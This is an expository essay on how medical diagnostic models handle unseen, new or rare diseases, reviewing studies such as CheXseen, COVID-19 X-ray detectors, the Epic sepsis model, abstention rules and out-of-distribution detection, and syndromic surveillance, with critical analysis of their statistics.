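Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, measured how often this matters by hiding diseases from a model. They used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients with labels for 14 observations. They dropped four labels, three because they overlapped with others and one because it recorded only medical devices. They treated three diseases as "seen": consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They treated six others as "unseen": oedema, lung lesion, atelectasis (partial collapse of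 a lung), fracture, pneumothorax and a group of other pleural problems. The tenth label was "No Disease".

The group then trained the same type of network in four ways and tested each version on 500 studies that radiologists had labelled by majority vote. The last three columns of the table give the AUC for telling any disease from no disease, grouped by which diseases the ill patients had.

| Model | Training images | Training labels | Seen diseases only | Unseen diseases only | Both |
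|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Diseases | All | All ten | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| Any Disease | All | Disease or no disease | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Subset-Unlabeled | All | "No Disease" and the three seen diseases | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| Subset-Unseen | Only those without unseen diseases | "No Disease" and the three seen diseases | 0.968 | 0.937 | 0.997 |

Removing the six labels did almost no harm. Over the whole test set, the difference in AUC between the Subset-Unlabeled and All Diseases models was 0.000 (95% confidence interval -0.003 to 0.003). Removing the images did more harm, leaving the Subset-Unseen model 0.010 below the All Diseases model overall (0.003 to 0.018). On patients who had only unseen diseases, it was 0.028 below the Subset-Unlabeled model (0.011 to 0.047), although the averages in the table differ by 0.020. When a seen disease was also present, the gap was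 0.004 (0.001 to 0.009).

Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to misclassify unseen diseases as "no disease" and that this could delay treatment dangerously. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but their wording is stronger than their results justify. The worst of the four models had an AUC of 0.937, which means it still rated a patient with an unseen disease as more abnormal than a healthy patient about 94% of the time. The study does not report how many patients each model would have declared healthy. Part of the difficulty is also unrelated to missing labels, since the All Diseases model, which had every label, reached an AUC of only 0.957 on the same patients, perhaps because some of these findings are hard to see.

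Images without disease labels most likely helped because they kept their "No Disease" label. In the Subset-Unlabeled data, an image showing only a fracture had a zero for all three seen diseases and for "No Disease", which contradicts the rule that a chest with none of the three diseases is healthy. The Subset-Unseen data contained no such images, so the rule fitted perfectly, and nothing in training pushed the model to learn anything subtler about what a healthy chest looks like. The Subset-Unlabeled model also had more images to learn from, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Using the same number of images in both sets would have helped to separate them.

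The larger training set also improved detection of the seen diseases. The Subset-Unlabeled model beat the Subset-Unseen model by 0.044 on average (0.033 to 0.054), though here too the separate averages, 0.888 and 0.861, imply a smaller gap. More surprisingly, the Subset-Unlabeled model also beat the All Diseases model by 0.033 (0.025 to 0.042). Shi and colleagues suggest that when a model learns many diseases at once, the updates for one can interfere with those for another. If so, adding diseases to the list can worsen detection of the others, at least for a network of this size.

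If a disease is in the hospital's archives but too rare for its own label, the practical advice is to keep its images in the training set, marked as not healthy. The archives have no images of a new disease, so the Subset-Unseen model's results are a better indication of what would happen. Those results are probably optimistic, because a new disease could look much less familiar than the six hidden findings, which were ordinary hospital problems, and because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

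### What the last layer throws away

CheXseen also suggests where the information about an unseen disease gets lost. Shi and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect unseen diseases from different parts of the network. The classifiers did slightly better using the features just before the last layer (AUC 0.873) than using the final outputs (0.860). The group suggests that the earlier layer may represent the unseen diseases, and that the last layer may discard that information because doing so reduces the training loss.

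The dimensions of the last layer make this plausible. A common chest X-ray network has 1,024 features and perhaps 18 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the features, so the features can change in at least 1,006 independent directions without changing any output. If a broken rib changes the features only along those directions, the features contain information about it that the outputs don't show the doctor. Still, the measured difference was only 0.013 (0.009 to 0.017), so most of the information the classifiers could use was still in the final outputs.

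In *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning*, Cohen, Dao and colleagues (2020) found that one of a network's final outputs predicted severity better than its full set of intermediate features. They trained the network on 88,079 X-rays from seven collections, none with any COVID-19 cases, then froze it and applied it to 94 X-rays of patients with COVID-19. Three experts had scored how much of each patient's lungs the disease affected, on a scale from 0 to 8. A straight-line fit to "lung opacity", one of the network's 18 outputs, predicted those scores with an average error of 1.14 points and a correlation of 0.80. A fit to all 1,024 features had an average error of 1.36 points and a correlation of 0.74.

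This result doesn't refute CheXseen's suggestion. Cohen and colleagues had only about 47 images for each fit, far too few to estimate 1,025 parameters reliably, and they name overfitting as a possible explanation. The network had also already learned to recognise opacity, and COVID-19 produces a lot of it. The last layer keeps the relevant information when a new disease appears as a finding the network was trained to label, but a disease with an unfamiliar sign would be a harder case.

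### Older models meet COVID-19

At least one commercial product had a similar advantage. *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested Lunit INSIGHT, software for detecting major chest diseases such as lung cancer, tuberculosis and pneumonia, on X-rays of 279 adults with confirmed COVID-19 in Daegu, South Korea, from the first months of the pandemic. The software found 174 of the 182 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 95.6%, compared with 91.2% for the hospital radiologists' reports. But it gave 11 false alarms among the 97 patients without pneumonia, a specificity of 88.7%, compared with 96.9% for the radiologists. An earlier letter, *Deep Learning Localization of Pneumonia* (Hurt, Kligerman and Hsiao, 2020), had tested another pneumonia detector, on five patients according to Jang and colleagues. Ridley, in *AI could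 help triage, monitor COVID-19 patients*, reported that its results were accurate, but five patients are too few to show much.

The Daegu comparison was easier than it sounds. The median age was 73.5 for patients with pneumonia and 32 for the others. Most of the others came from a single treatment centre, and more than half had no symptoms. For most patients, the reference answer came from radiologists looking at the same X-rays as the software. Among the 108 patients who also had a CT scan, which shows the lungs in more detail, the software's AUC was 0.749, down from 0.921 in the full group.

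More importantly, everyone in the study had COVID-19. The study measured how well the software detected pneumonia, as Jang and colleagues point out, and could not measure whether it recognised a new disease. Judging the results by infection instead shows both kinds of error. The software flagged 185 of the 279 infected people, but could only give them an existing label, pneumonia. By the study's criteria, the other 94, a third of the total, were negative. That was correct for the 86 who had no pneumonia, but a clinic that took "negative" to mean "not ill" would have sent infectious people home.

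The Epic Sepsis Model, which works from medical records, did worse. Many American hospitals use it to raise an alert when a patient seems likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its alerts in the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and reached 23% a week later. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

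Some of the alerts were probably errors in which the model mistook COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Other alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. The study shows that a new disease can change a model's behaviour within weeks, even though nobody has altered the model. Even a correct alert could start the wrong treatment for a patient with a virus, because hospitals had built their response to alerts mainly around bacterial infection.

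Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays, but also a low share of correct alerts and a heavy alert burden. Those figures come from the diseases that hospitals now see, so they don't show how the new version would perform in another pandemic.

### Foundation models and findings without labels

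Users of newer imaging systems can, to some extent, add a disease to the list of those the system detects after it has been trained. These systems build on *foundation models*, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One type, the vision-language model, learns from pairs of images and text to place both in a common space, where an X-ray ends up close to a description that fits it. To look for a goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland), the user supplies a phrase such as "X-ray showing a goitre", and the model measures how close the image is to the phrase, without needing labelled pictures of goitres.

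The 2026 chest X-ray contest tested systems on six findings that the organisers had withheld from the training labels: enlarged lymph nodes, bullae (air pockets in the lung), goitre, infarction, osteopenia (low bone density) and scoliosis (a curved spine). Teams could use the names of these findings but no labelled examples of them. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team's system reached an average AUC of 0.807 on the six, compared with 0.926 for the same team on the 30 known labels. The second team reached 0.671 and the third 0.590. The other four entries scored close to 0.5, which is the AUC expected from guessing.

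The winning score is a real achievement for findings without labels, and no model with a fixed list could have produced it. But the winner did badly when its ranking was turned into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was 0.118, lower than the 0.230 of three entries whose ranking was no better than chance. Those three probably marked nearly everything as present. A better threshold would presumably have helped the winner, but choosing one requires labelled cases of the disease, and a clinic has none for an unseen disease.

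The test was also narrower than the organisers' term "open-world" suggests. Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, so the systems were in effect choosing from a second closed list. They never had to decide whether a chest was healthy or had something unexpected in it. Of the 305 test images from the main source, 245 showed scoliosis, which is neither rare nor new. The 79 images from a second source included three infarctions and one case of osteopenia. Dong and colleagues describe that second set as an initial stress test and caution against treating it as an estimate of performance in practice.

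"Unseen" is a loose word here too. The contest's rules excluded only supervised training on the six findings, so the findings could still appear in the training data. The winning model had learned from X-rays paired with written reports, some of which may well have mentioned a curved spine. This indirect exposure helps with a rare disease that has an established name and a published description, and developers should use it. A new disease has no name or description yet. In December 2019 a radiologist could have asked such a model about hazy patches in both lungs, and it might have found them, but somebody would first have had to notice that the patches were worth asking about.

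## Can a model be trained to say that it does not recognise a disease?

In December 2019 nobody could have typed the name of COVID-19 into a diagnostic model, but a model doesn't need a name for a disease in order to abstain. The classic rule for abstention, which Chow published in 1970, compares two costs. A wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs a smaller amount, $c$. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest posterior probability among the diseases on the list, answering has an expected cost of $1-p_{\max}$, so the model should abstain when

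$$p_{\max} < 1-c$$

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the model abstains whenever its best answer has a probability below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't need exact probabilities. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, so the model only has to learn to put each case on the correct side of 0.8.

### A new disease can look certain

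Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss if the probabilities are true. For the patient with the new virus in the softmax example, the model's probability of influenza was 0.84, while the true one was about 0.04. Since 0.84 is above the limit of 0.8, the doctor gets a diagnosis of influenza and no warning. With a limit of 0.9, the model would withhold a diagnosis for this patient, but also for every ordinary case between 0.8 and 0.9. A new disease that looked more like influenza could still score 0.95.

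A model may need to abstain because an input is too noisy for an accurate answer, or because it comes from outside the training distribution. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) includes both reasons in its definition of the task. Chow's rule, however, deals only with noise and ambiguity. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives an example in which all the known classes are equally likely, so Chow's rule rejects every case although the best possible rule would accept them all. In a second example, Chow's rule accepts every case that the best rule would reject.

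The same paper gives a rule with the missing term. In slightly simplified notation, the model should abstain when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-p_{\max}) \;+\; c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for abstaining on a patient with a listed disease, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for answering for a patient with an unlisted one. $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ measure how common the features $x$ are in each of those groups. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$, the first term for the patient with the new virus is only 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064, which is too small to trigger abstention. But if these features are equally common in both groups, the second term adds 0.4 and the model abstains.

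A pure novelty detector tries to separate unfamiliar cases from all familiar ones, but a clinic would probably rather separate the cases that the model gets right from everything else, whether unfamiliar or merely difficult. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) describes this practical difference.

Nobody can calculate $P_{\text{out}}$ for a new disease, because nobody has images of it. Developers who want a model to detect new diseases therefore have to train it on something else.

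### Normal or abnormal

One option is to train the model to detect whether anything is wrong, instead of which disease a patient has. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, trained a network with a single output, the probability that an X-ray shows at least one finding that may need follow-up. They used 250,066 images from hospitals in five Indian cities and took the labels from the radiologists' reports. They removed all known cases of tuberculosis, and the images dated from 2010 to 2018, before COVID-19 existed.

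On two sets of patients tested for tuberculosis, the network reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97, even though its training data did not include the disease. On two sets of patients tested for COVID-19, it reached only 0.68 and 0.65. The comparison groups explain much of this gap, so the results do not show that the method works for an old disease and fails for a new one.

The COVID-19 images came from people who visited two Chicago hospitals in March 2020. Patients counted as negative if they had at least two negative tests in a row and no positive one. Many of them were ill with something else, and 24.9% of the negatives in one set and 31.5% in the other had abnormal X-rays. The network was right to flag those patients, but doing so lowered its AUC. Many people with COVID-19 also have normal chest X-rays, which contain nothing for the network to detect.

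Imagine a perfect detector that gives every abnormal X-ray the same high score and every normal one the same low score. If a share $a$ of the COVID-19 patients and a share $b$ of the comparison patients have abnormal X-rays, its AUC for COVID-19 is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If $a$ were 60%, an invented figure, the perfect detector would score 0.68 on the first Chicago set and 0.64 on the second. The real network scored about the same. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence that it missed abnormal lungs, but fairly good evidence that "abnormal" is a poor substitute for "has COVID-19" in a hospital full of sick people.

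The choice of threshold shows the same problem for doctors. At the setting meant to catch 95% of cases, the network called only 5.9% of patients negative in the first Chicago set and 9.8% in the second, so it flagged nearly everyone. Nabulsi and colleagues also report that it detected 95.2% of 21 infected patients whose first laboratory test had been falsely negative. If they used the same setting for that figure, it means little, because the network would have flagged most uninfected patients too.

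A normal-or-abnormal model is more useful for deciding whose X-ray a radiologist should read first. In a simulation that assumed every image takes equally long to read, sorting the images by score shortened the average wait for patients with the disease by 21–28% in the tuberculosis sets and by 8–13% in the COVID-19 sets. A patient with a new disease could benefit from that, but the radiologist can't tell from the flag that the disease is new, because a patient with ordinary pneumonia gets the same flag.

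### Anomaly detection without the disease

Another approach uses no disease labels at all. Khan, Khoshbakhtian and Ashraf (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Approach to Identify Early Cases in a Pandemic*, trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Theirs reduced each X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels to 128 numbers. The loss was the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

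$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt version of image $x_i$. An autoencoder that has trained only on healthy chests should rebuild a healthy chest well and an unfamiliar one badly, so the size of the error can serve as a novelty score.

The group had 8,851 X-rays of healthy people, 6,052 of people with other kinds of pneumonia and 498 of people with COVID-19, and kept the COVID-19 images out of training. After training on healthy chests alone, the autoencoder separated COVID-19 from healthy chests with an AUC of 0.765. Adding other pneumonias to both the training set and the comparison images lowered the AUC to 0.690. With only other pneumonias in both, it was 0.678.

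The lower figures measure something closer to what a doctor would need in a pandemic. The AUC of 0.765 measures how well the system tells sick lungs from healthy ones, which a radiologist can already do. The AUC of 0.678 means that a COVID-19 image gets a higher novelty score than an ordinary pneumonia image about two times in three. Khan and colleagues call this "reasonable confidence", which seems generous. They suggest that the two kinds of pneumonia are hard to separate because they look alike on an X-ray. The loss may also contribute, since it weights every pixel equally, and a faint haze in one lung may change the image less than a pacemaker or an unusual posture does.

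In *COVID-19-CT-CXR*, Peng, Tang and colleagues (2020) report a better result with a harder training set. They trained a one-class detector on 37,829 X-rays without COVID-19, which included 14 kinds of abnormality as well as images with no finding. On 184 images with COVID-19 and 184 without, the detector reached an AUC of 0.828, with a sensitivity of 0.772 and specificity of 0.765.

That is surprising, because Khan and colleagues had found that adding other diseases to the training set made the task harder. Peng's group used a different method, which may account for some of the gain. But the group's COVID-19 images came from figures in journal articles, while the others came from an American hospital collection. Journals crop and compress their figures, and doctors tend to publish striking cases. The detector could have scored well partly by recognising journal figures, and the experiment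 cannot separate this from recognising a disease. X-rays of other diseases from the same journals would have been a better comparison group.

### Training on other rare conditions

Hospitals do have examples of diseases too scarce to include in a model's list of possible diagnoses. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used such cases to prepare a model for diseases it had not seen. The data were 14,427 cases from 17 clinics in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each formed that list, and the other 199 were the outliers. "Rare" again means scarce in the dataset, since the outliers include common conditions such as insect bites, burns and scabies.

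The group divided the outlier conditions into 68 for training, 66 for adjusting the system and 65 for the final test, with no condition in more than one set. Otherwise, the model could have passed the test by memorising the outliers.

A simple way to use the training outliers is to give the model one extra output for "other". Guha Roy and colleagues suspected that a single category would struggle to cover conditions as different as a burn and a fungal infection, so they gave the model 68 extra outputs, one for each training outlier. The probability that a case is an outlier is the sum over those outputs:

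$$p(\text{out}\mid x) = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{training outliers}} p(k\mid x)$$

They then trained with a *hierarchical* loss that has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{fine}} + \lambda L_{\text{coarse}}$$

$L_{\text{fine}}$ is the cross-entropy over all 94 conditions. $L_{\text{coarse}}$ is the cross-entropy over two answers, "on the list" and "outlier". For a photograph of a burn, $L_{\text{coarse}}$ falls when probability moves from the listed conditions to any of the 68 extra outputs, even the wrong one. This matters for an unseen condition, which may fit none of the 68 well. If each gets a probability of only 0.01, they still add up to 0.68, and the model can abstain.

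The table shows results on the 65 test conditions. The first row is the score that Chow's rule uses. The third column gives the share of patients with listed conditions whom the system would wrongly flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the outlier cases.

| Method | AUC for outliers | Listed cases wrongly flagged | Accuracy on listed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, no outliers in training | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
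| One "other" output | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 extra outputs, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 extra outputs, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| 68 extra outputs, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.751 | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| 68 extra outputs, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.713 | 80.7% | 50.5% |
| Combination of five models | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Adding a single "other" output raised the AUC by 0.035, and splitting it into separate conditions added another 0.027. A small coarse term then reduced the wrong flags, but with a large one ($\lambda = 1$) the model detected outliers slightly worse than a model that had never trained on any, and it misdiagnosed half the listed cases. The group thinks that a heavy coarse term blurs the differences between individual conditions, which both tasks apparently depend on.

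Variety in the training outliers also seems to help. The AUC rose from 0.731 with 17 outlier conditions in training to 0.774 with 34 and 0.794 with all 68. Adding conditions also added photographs, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered. The combined model did best on the most dangerous outliers, with an AUC of 0.892, though the test set had only 64 such cases.

These are real improvements, and the experiment is the most careful of those described here. But to catch 95% of the unseen conditions, the best version would have to withhold a diagnosis from 61% of the patients whose condition was on its list.

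Guha Roy and colleagues therefore also weighted the errors by how serious they were. Their cost matrix assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis, and to any diagnosis from the list when the patient has an outlier. Abstaining on a listed condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the patient can still seek advice elsewhere. A dermatologist checked these values, but the group calls them rough approximations. The combined model had the lowest penalty at the threshold that caught 92% of outliers.

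The group did not use the matrix in training and leaves that for future work. The best threshold under the matrix also depends on the proportion of outliers, which was 44% in the test cases but only about 20% in the original clinics. Suppose the model correctly identifies 76% of listed cases, and let $u$ be the probability that a patient has an unlisted condition. The average penalty is then $u + 0.24(1-u)$ for answering and $0.5(1-u)$ for abstaining, so abstaining has the lower penalty only when $u$ is above about 21%.

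### When the "unseen" disease helps to set up the detector

Developers can keep a disease out of the main training set and still use it later to adjust the detector. In the CheXseen experiment, for example, Shi and colleagues fitted small classifiers to the features of their X-ray networks and used the output as an "unseen score". The score reached an AUC of 0.870 with features from the network trained without any images of the six hidden diseases, almost the same as the 0.875 with features from the network trained on all six with labels.

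But the group fitted these classifiers on 200 X-ray studies labelled for those same six diseases. The score therefore shows that a small set of labelled X-rays is enough to adapt an existing network to diseases it wasn't originally trained on. This could be valuable a month into an outbreak, when a hospital has confirmed some cases, but it can't help with the first patient.

Thresholds raise the same issue. Nabulsi and colleagues set theirs for COVID-19 using 200 images with known test results from one of the two Chicago hospitals. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUCs, but nobody could have set it this way before there was a test for COVID-19.

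In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) held out one skin disease, actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage), and trained a separate yes-or-no output for each of seven others. If no output passed its own threshold, the system called the case unknown. Overall accuracy was 65.2%, and the average accuracy across the eight categories was 58.1%. They chose the thresholds to maximise that average on a validation set that included 428 images of actinic keratosis, so the thresholds were tuned partly on the disease that was meant to be unknown.

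Detection methods are still commonly tuned with examples of the novel category they are meant to detect. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that most of these methods come from work on everyday photographs, so it tunes them again for each benchmark, using examples of the novel category where the benchmark supplies them. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it probably makes all of them look better than they would in the first week of a new disease.

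### Near and far novelty

A photograph of a dog is easy to tell from a chest X-ray. Researchers call this kind of difference *far* novelty, and an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise ordinary image *near* novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) defines near novelty as a class missing from training but drawn from the same dataset, and far novelty as an image from a different dataset. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines whether deep learning is worth its complexity for telling photographs of the retina from other images, which may be relatively easy because clinics take retinal photographs in such a standard way. Screening out wrong images is useful in a busy clinic, but doing it well is not evidence that a system can spot a new disease. Mohseni and colleagues found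 that existing detectors did well on images from another domain and poorly on an unfamiliar skin disease.

Newer benchmarks test the two separately. *CLASP* (2026), a detection method for models that link images to text, treats normal chests and pneumonia as known and other chest findings as novel. It tests children's X-rays and everyday photographs separately. The known and novel chest images come from partly overlapping collections, and the benchmark removes the duplicates. This overlap should make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the source. The brain-scan test is weaker because it takes healthy scans from one collection and tumours from another, so a high score could come from a difference between scanners, as with the journal figures.

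*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in several settings, no algorithm trained only on known classes is guaranteed to learn to detect unknown ones, however much data it has. One such setting is where known and unknown cases overlap. Suppose some X-rays of a new viral pneumonia look exactly like X-rays of an old one. The training data contain only the old disease, so they are the same whether or not the new virus exists. The right decision about those X-rays may depend on whether it exists, but an algorithm trained on the same data must make the same decision either way.

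The paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, and some of them may hold in practice. Detection would be much more likely to succeed for a new disease with a distinctive appearance. If the disease looks like ordinary pneumonia, the evidence has to come from outside the image, such as where the patient has been or who else is ill.

### Five hundred false alarms

Even a detector far better than any of these would run into the prevalence problem. Suppose that 10,000 patients visit a hospital, two of them have a new disease, and a novelty detector catches both with a specificity of 95%. Of the other 9,998 patients, it flags

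$$0.05 \times 9{,}998 \approx 500$$

so 2 of about 502 alarms are correct, or 0.4%. A specificity of 99% would still give 100 false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to be 99.98%.

A doctor who follows up every alarm has to examine about 250 patients to find one with the new disease, with no indication from the alarm of what to look for. Under Guha Roy's cost matrix, the sensible response would be to ignore the alarms, because the 0.4% chance that a flagged patient has the disease is far below the 21% at which abstaining becomes worthwhile. Someone worried about a pandemic would give a missed case much more weight, and might then accept the 500 alarms.

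The false alarms are also uneven across diseases. Models tend to give lower probabilities to diseases with few training images, and Mohseni and colleagues point out that a single threshold for all diseases causes false alarms in those classes, so they gave each disease its own threshold. A patient with a scarce but known disease may benefit from a referral, since the model is more likely to be wrong about such a case. But a model that abstains on most of its scarce diseases has in effect stopped diagnosing them.

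### Clusters

In 1981 the Centers for Disease Control was the only supplier in the United States of pentamidine, a drug for a rare lung infection called *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Sandra Ford, a drug technician there, noticed an unusual number of requests for the drug to treat young men with no known reason for a weakened immune system. These requests were among the first signs of AIDS.

Those doctors had correctly diagnosed the men with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. It was an old disease, and a model with that disease on its list could have identified it with justified confidence. A novelty detector that examined one X-ray at a time would have had nothing new to flag. The number of cases and the kind of patient were new, and only someone who saw requests from many hospitals could notice that.

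A group of similar patients is also easier to distinguish from false alarms than a single patient is. Suppose that each of the 500 false alarms has a 1 in 1,000 chance of involving a particular complaint, such as loss of smell. On average 0.5 of them will, and if the alarms are independent, five or more will do so by chance only about once in 5,800 batches of this size. Five such patients together are therefore strong evidence that something has happened, even though any one of them would look like another false alarm. But nobody knows beforehand which complaint to count, and a program that watches 5,000 equally uncommon complaints will find an average of nearly one such cluster per batch by chance.

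Health departments already watch for clusters through *syndromic surveillance*, which counts early signs of illness before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. *Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) reviews systems that use emergency visits, pharmacy sales and reports from the public, and describes them as a complement to conventional reporting, which is often slow to detect new infections. But many of these systems sort patients into fixed categories such as "respiratory" or "gastrointestinal". These categories are also a closed label set, applied to a whole city, so a few patients with an odd combination of symptoms can go unnoticed in a large category.

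*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed to work without fixed symptom categories. It learns new groupings of symptoms from the short free-text notes that emergency departments make of each patient's main complaint. It then searches for clusters, which are places and groups of people in which a grouping has become unusually common. Because many clusters are real but unimportant, health officials mark the ones that matter to them, and the system uses those judgements to sort later clusters.

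New York City's health department evaluated the results without knowing which method had produced them. The new system found more events of public-health interest than a leading existing method, with a lower rate of false positives. An event of interest isn't necessarily a new disease, so this is only indirect evidence about the next pandemic. It does suggest that a system can drop the fixed list without raising more false alarms, provided that it looks for groups and people keep correcting it.

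Clusters help most when a disease spreads from person to person or has a local cause, such as contaminated food. Two patients with a new inherited disease may live a thousand kilometres apart and so never form a local cluster.

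## Why are rare diseases missed even when they are in the training data?

A model can miss an inherited disease that affects a few hundred people even when the disease has a published description, is on the model's list of diagnoses and appears in the training cases. In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) attribute this to the training objective. It averages the loss over patients, so a disease influences the model in proportion to how many patients have it.

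Azhir and colleagues begin with a real patient, a healthy 23-year-old woman who took a short course of Bactrim, an antibiotic, for acne. She developed acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which fluid fills the lungs and too little oxygen reaches the blood, and she got worse so quickly that her doctors considered a lung transplant. Her blood cultures grew no bacteria, and tests for autoimmune disease did not explain her illness. The doctors suspected a very rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. According to Azhir and colleagues, the system had been trained mostly on ARDS cases caused by sepsis, pneumonia and injury, and it relied heavily on rising inflammatory markers and positive cultures.

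### The frequency argument

Azhir and colleagues describe the patient population as a mixture of two groups:

$$P(x) = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{common}}(x) + \pi\,P_{\text{rare}}(x)$$

Here $P_{\text{common}}$ and $P_{\text{rare}}$ are bell-shaped distributions of patient features, each with its own centre and spread, and $\pi$ is the share of patients with the rare presentation, which is well below 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ by following the *gradient* of the average loss, which gives the direction and steepness of its change. Azhir and colleagues claim that rare cases contribute very little to it:

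$$\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{rare}}[\nabla_\theta L] \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, \lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{common}}[\nabla_\theta L] \rVert$$

If rare cases make up a fraction $\pi$ = 0.1% of the training data, they have at most about a thousandth of the influence that common cases have on the trained parameters. The parameters approach $\theta_{\text{common}} + \varepsilon(\pi)$, where $\theta_{\text{common}}$ fits only the common presentation and $\varepsilon(\pi)$, the correction for rare cases, goes to zero as $\pi$ does.

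The argument is right that an average weights patients by frequency, but it doesn't follow that the finished model must be wrong about rare ones. Grouping patients with the same features $x$, the average loss is

$$L = \sum_x P(x)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p(x), Y)\mid x\big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's output for those patients. If the model is flexible enough to choose each $p(x)$ separately, it minimises the sum by minimising every term on its own. Multiplying a term by a tiny $P(x)$ makes it shallower but leaves its lowest point where it was, and with a proper loss that point is the true probability. A model that minimised a proper loss exactly would therefore be right about every kind of patient, including one in a million.

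The inequality also fails at the end of training. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so

$$(1-\pi)\,g_{\text{common}} + \pi\, g_{\text{rare}} = 0$$

where each $g$ is the average gradient within a group. The two weighted pulls are equal in size and opposite in direction. The inequality makes the rare pull far smaller, which is impossible unless both are zero, and in that case the two groups aren't competing at all. If the inequality instead refers to the average pull per patient, it fails by more, because at $\pi = 0.1\%$ each rare patient must pull 999 times as hard as each common one. It does roughly describe the start of training, when the model is about equally wrong about everybody and a group's pull depends mainly on its size.

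### When the model has to compromise

Frequency matters when the model can't satisfy both groups. Suppose that patients with certain blood results have a 10% chance of lung failure within a day, except for 1 in 100 who are reacting to a drug and have a 60% chance. A flexible model that reads the medication list can output 10% and 60%, and those remain the best outputs however rare the reaction is. A model too simple to combine the drug with the blood results has to give all these patients one answer, and the best one is

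$$0.99 \times 10\% + 0.01 \times 60\% = 10.5\%$$

If a model gives the same estimate for 99 common cases and one rare case, the estimate can be wrong by 0.5 percentage points for each common case and by 49.5 points for the rare one. Training leaves it there because the 99 small errors add up to 49.5 and offset the large error in the opposite direction. A model with limited capacity therefore makes compromises that favour the common cases.

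A model that never receives the medication list also outputs 10.5%, but it does so because that is the correct probability given its inputs. Only another input would improve the prediction.

Even a flexible model can struggle with a rare disease because it has too few examples to learn from. If 100,000 records include 10 patients with a disease and 6 of them had a fever, the estimated share with fever is 60%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Counting each of the 10 patients a thousand times in the loss changes neither the estimate nor its uncertainty. The extra weight can change how the model balances errors on rare and common diseases, but it adds no information about the rare one. A large network may also memorise the 10 patients, which lowers the training loss without improving predictions for new patients with the disease.

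For large modern networks, scarce data is probably a bigger problem than limited capacity, though capacity may still matter. In the CheXseen experiment, a network with more disease labels to learn was worse at detecting three of those diseases. The Bactrim case can't settle the question because Azhir and colleagues did not test the warning system. The system may have lacked the relevant input, or its training data may have included too few drug reactions or none. If there were none, the reaction was an unseen disease.

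### One patient in ten thousand

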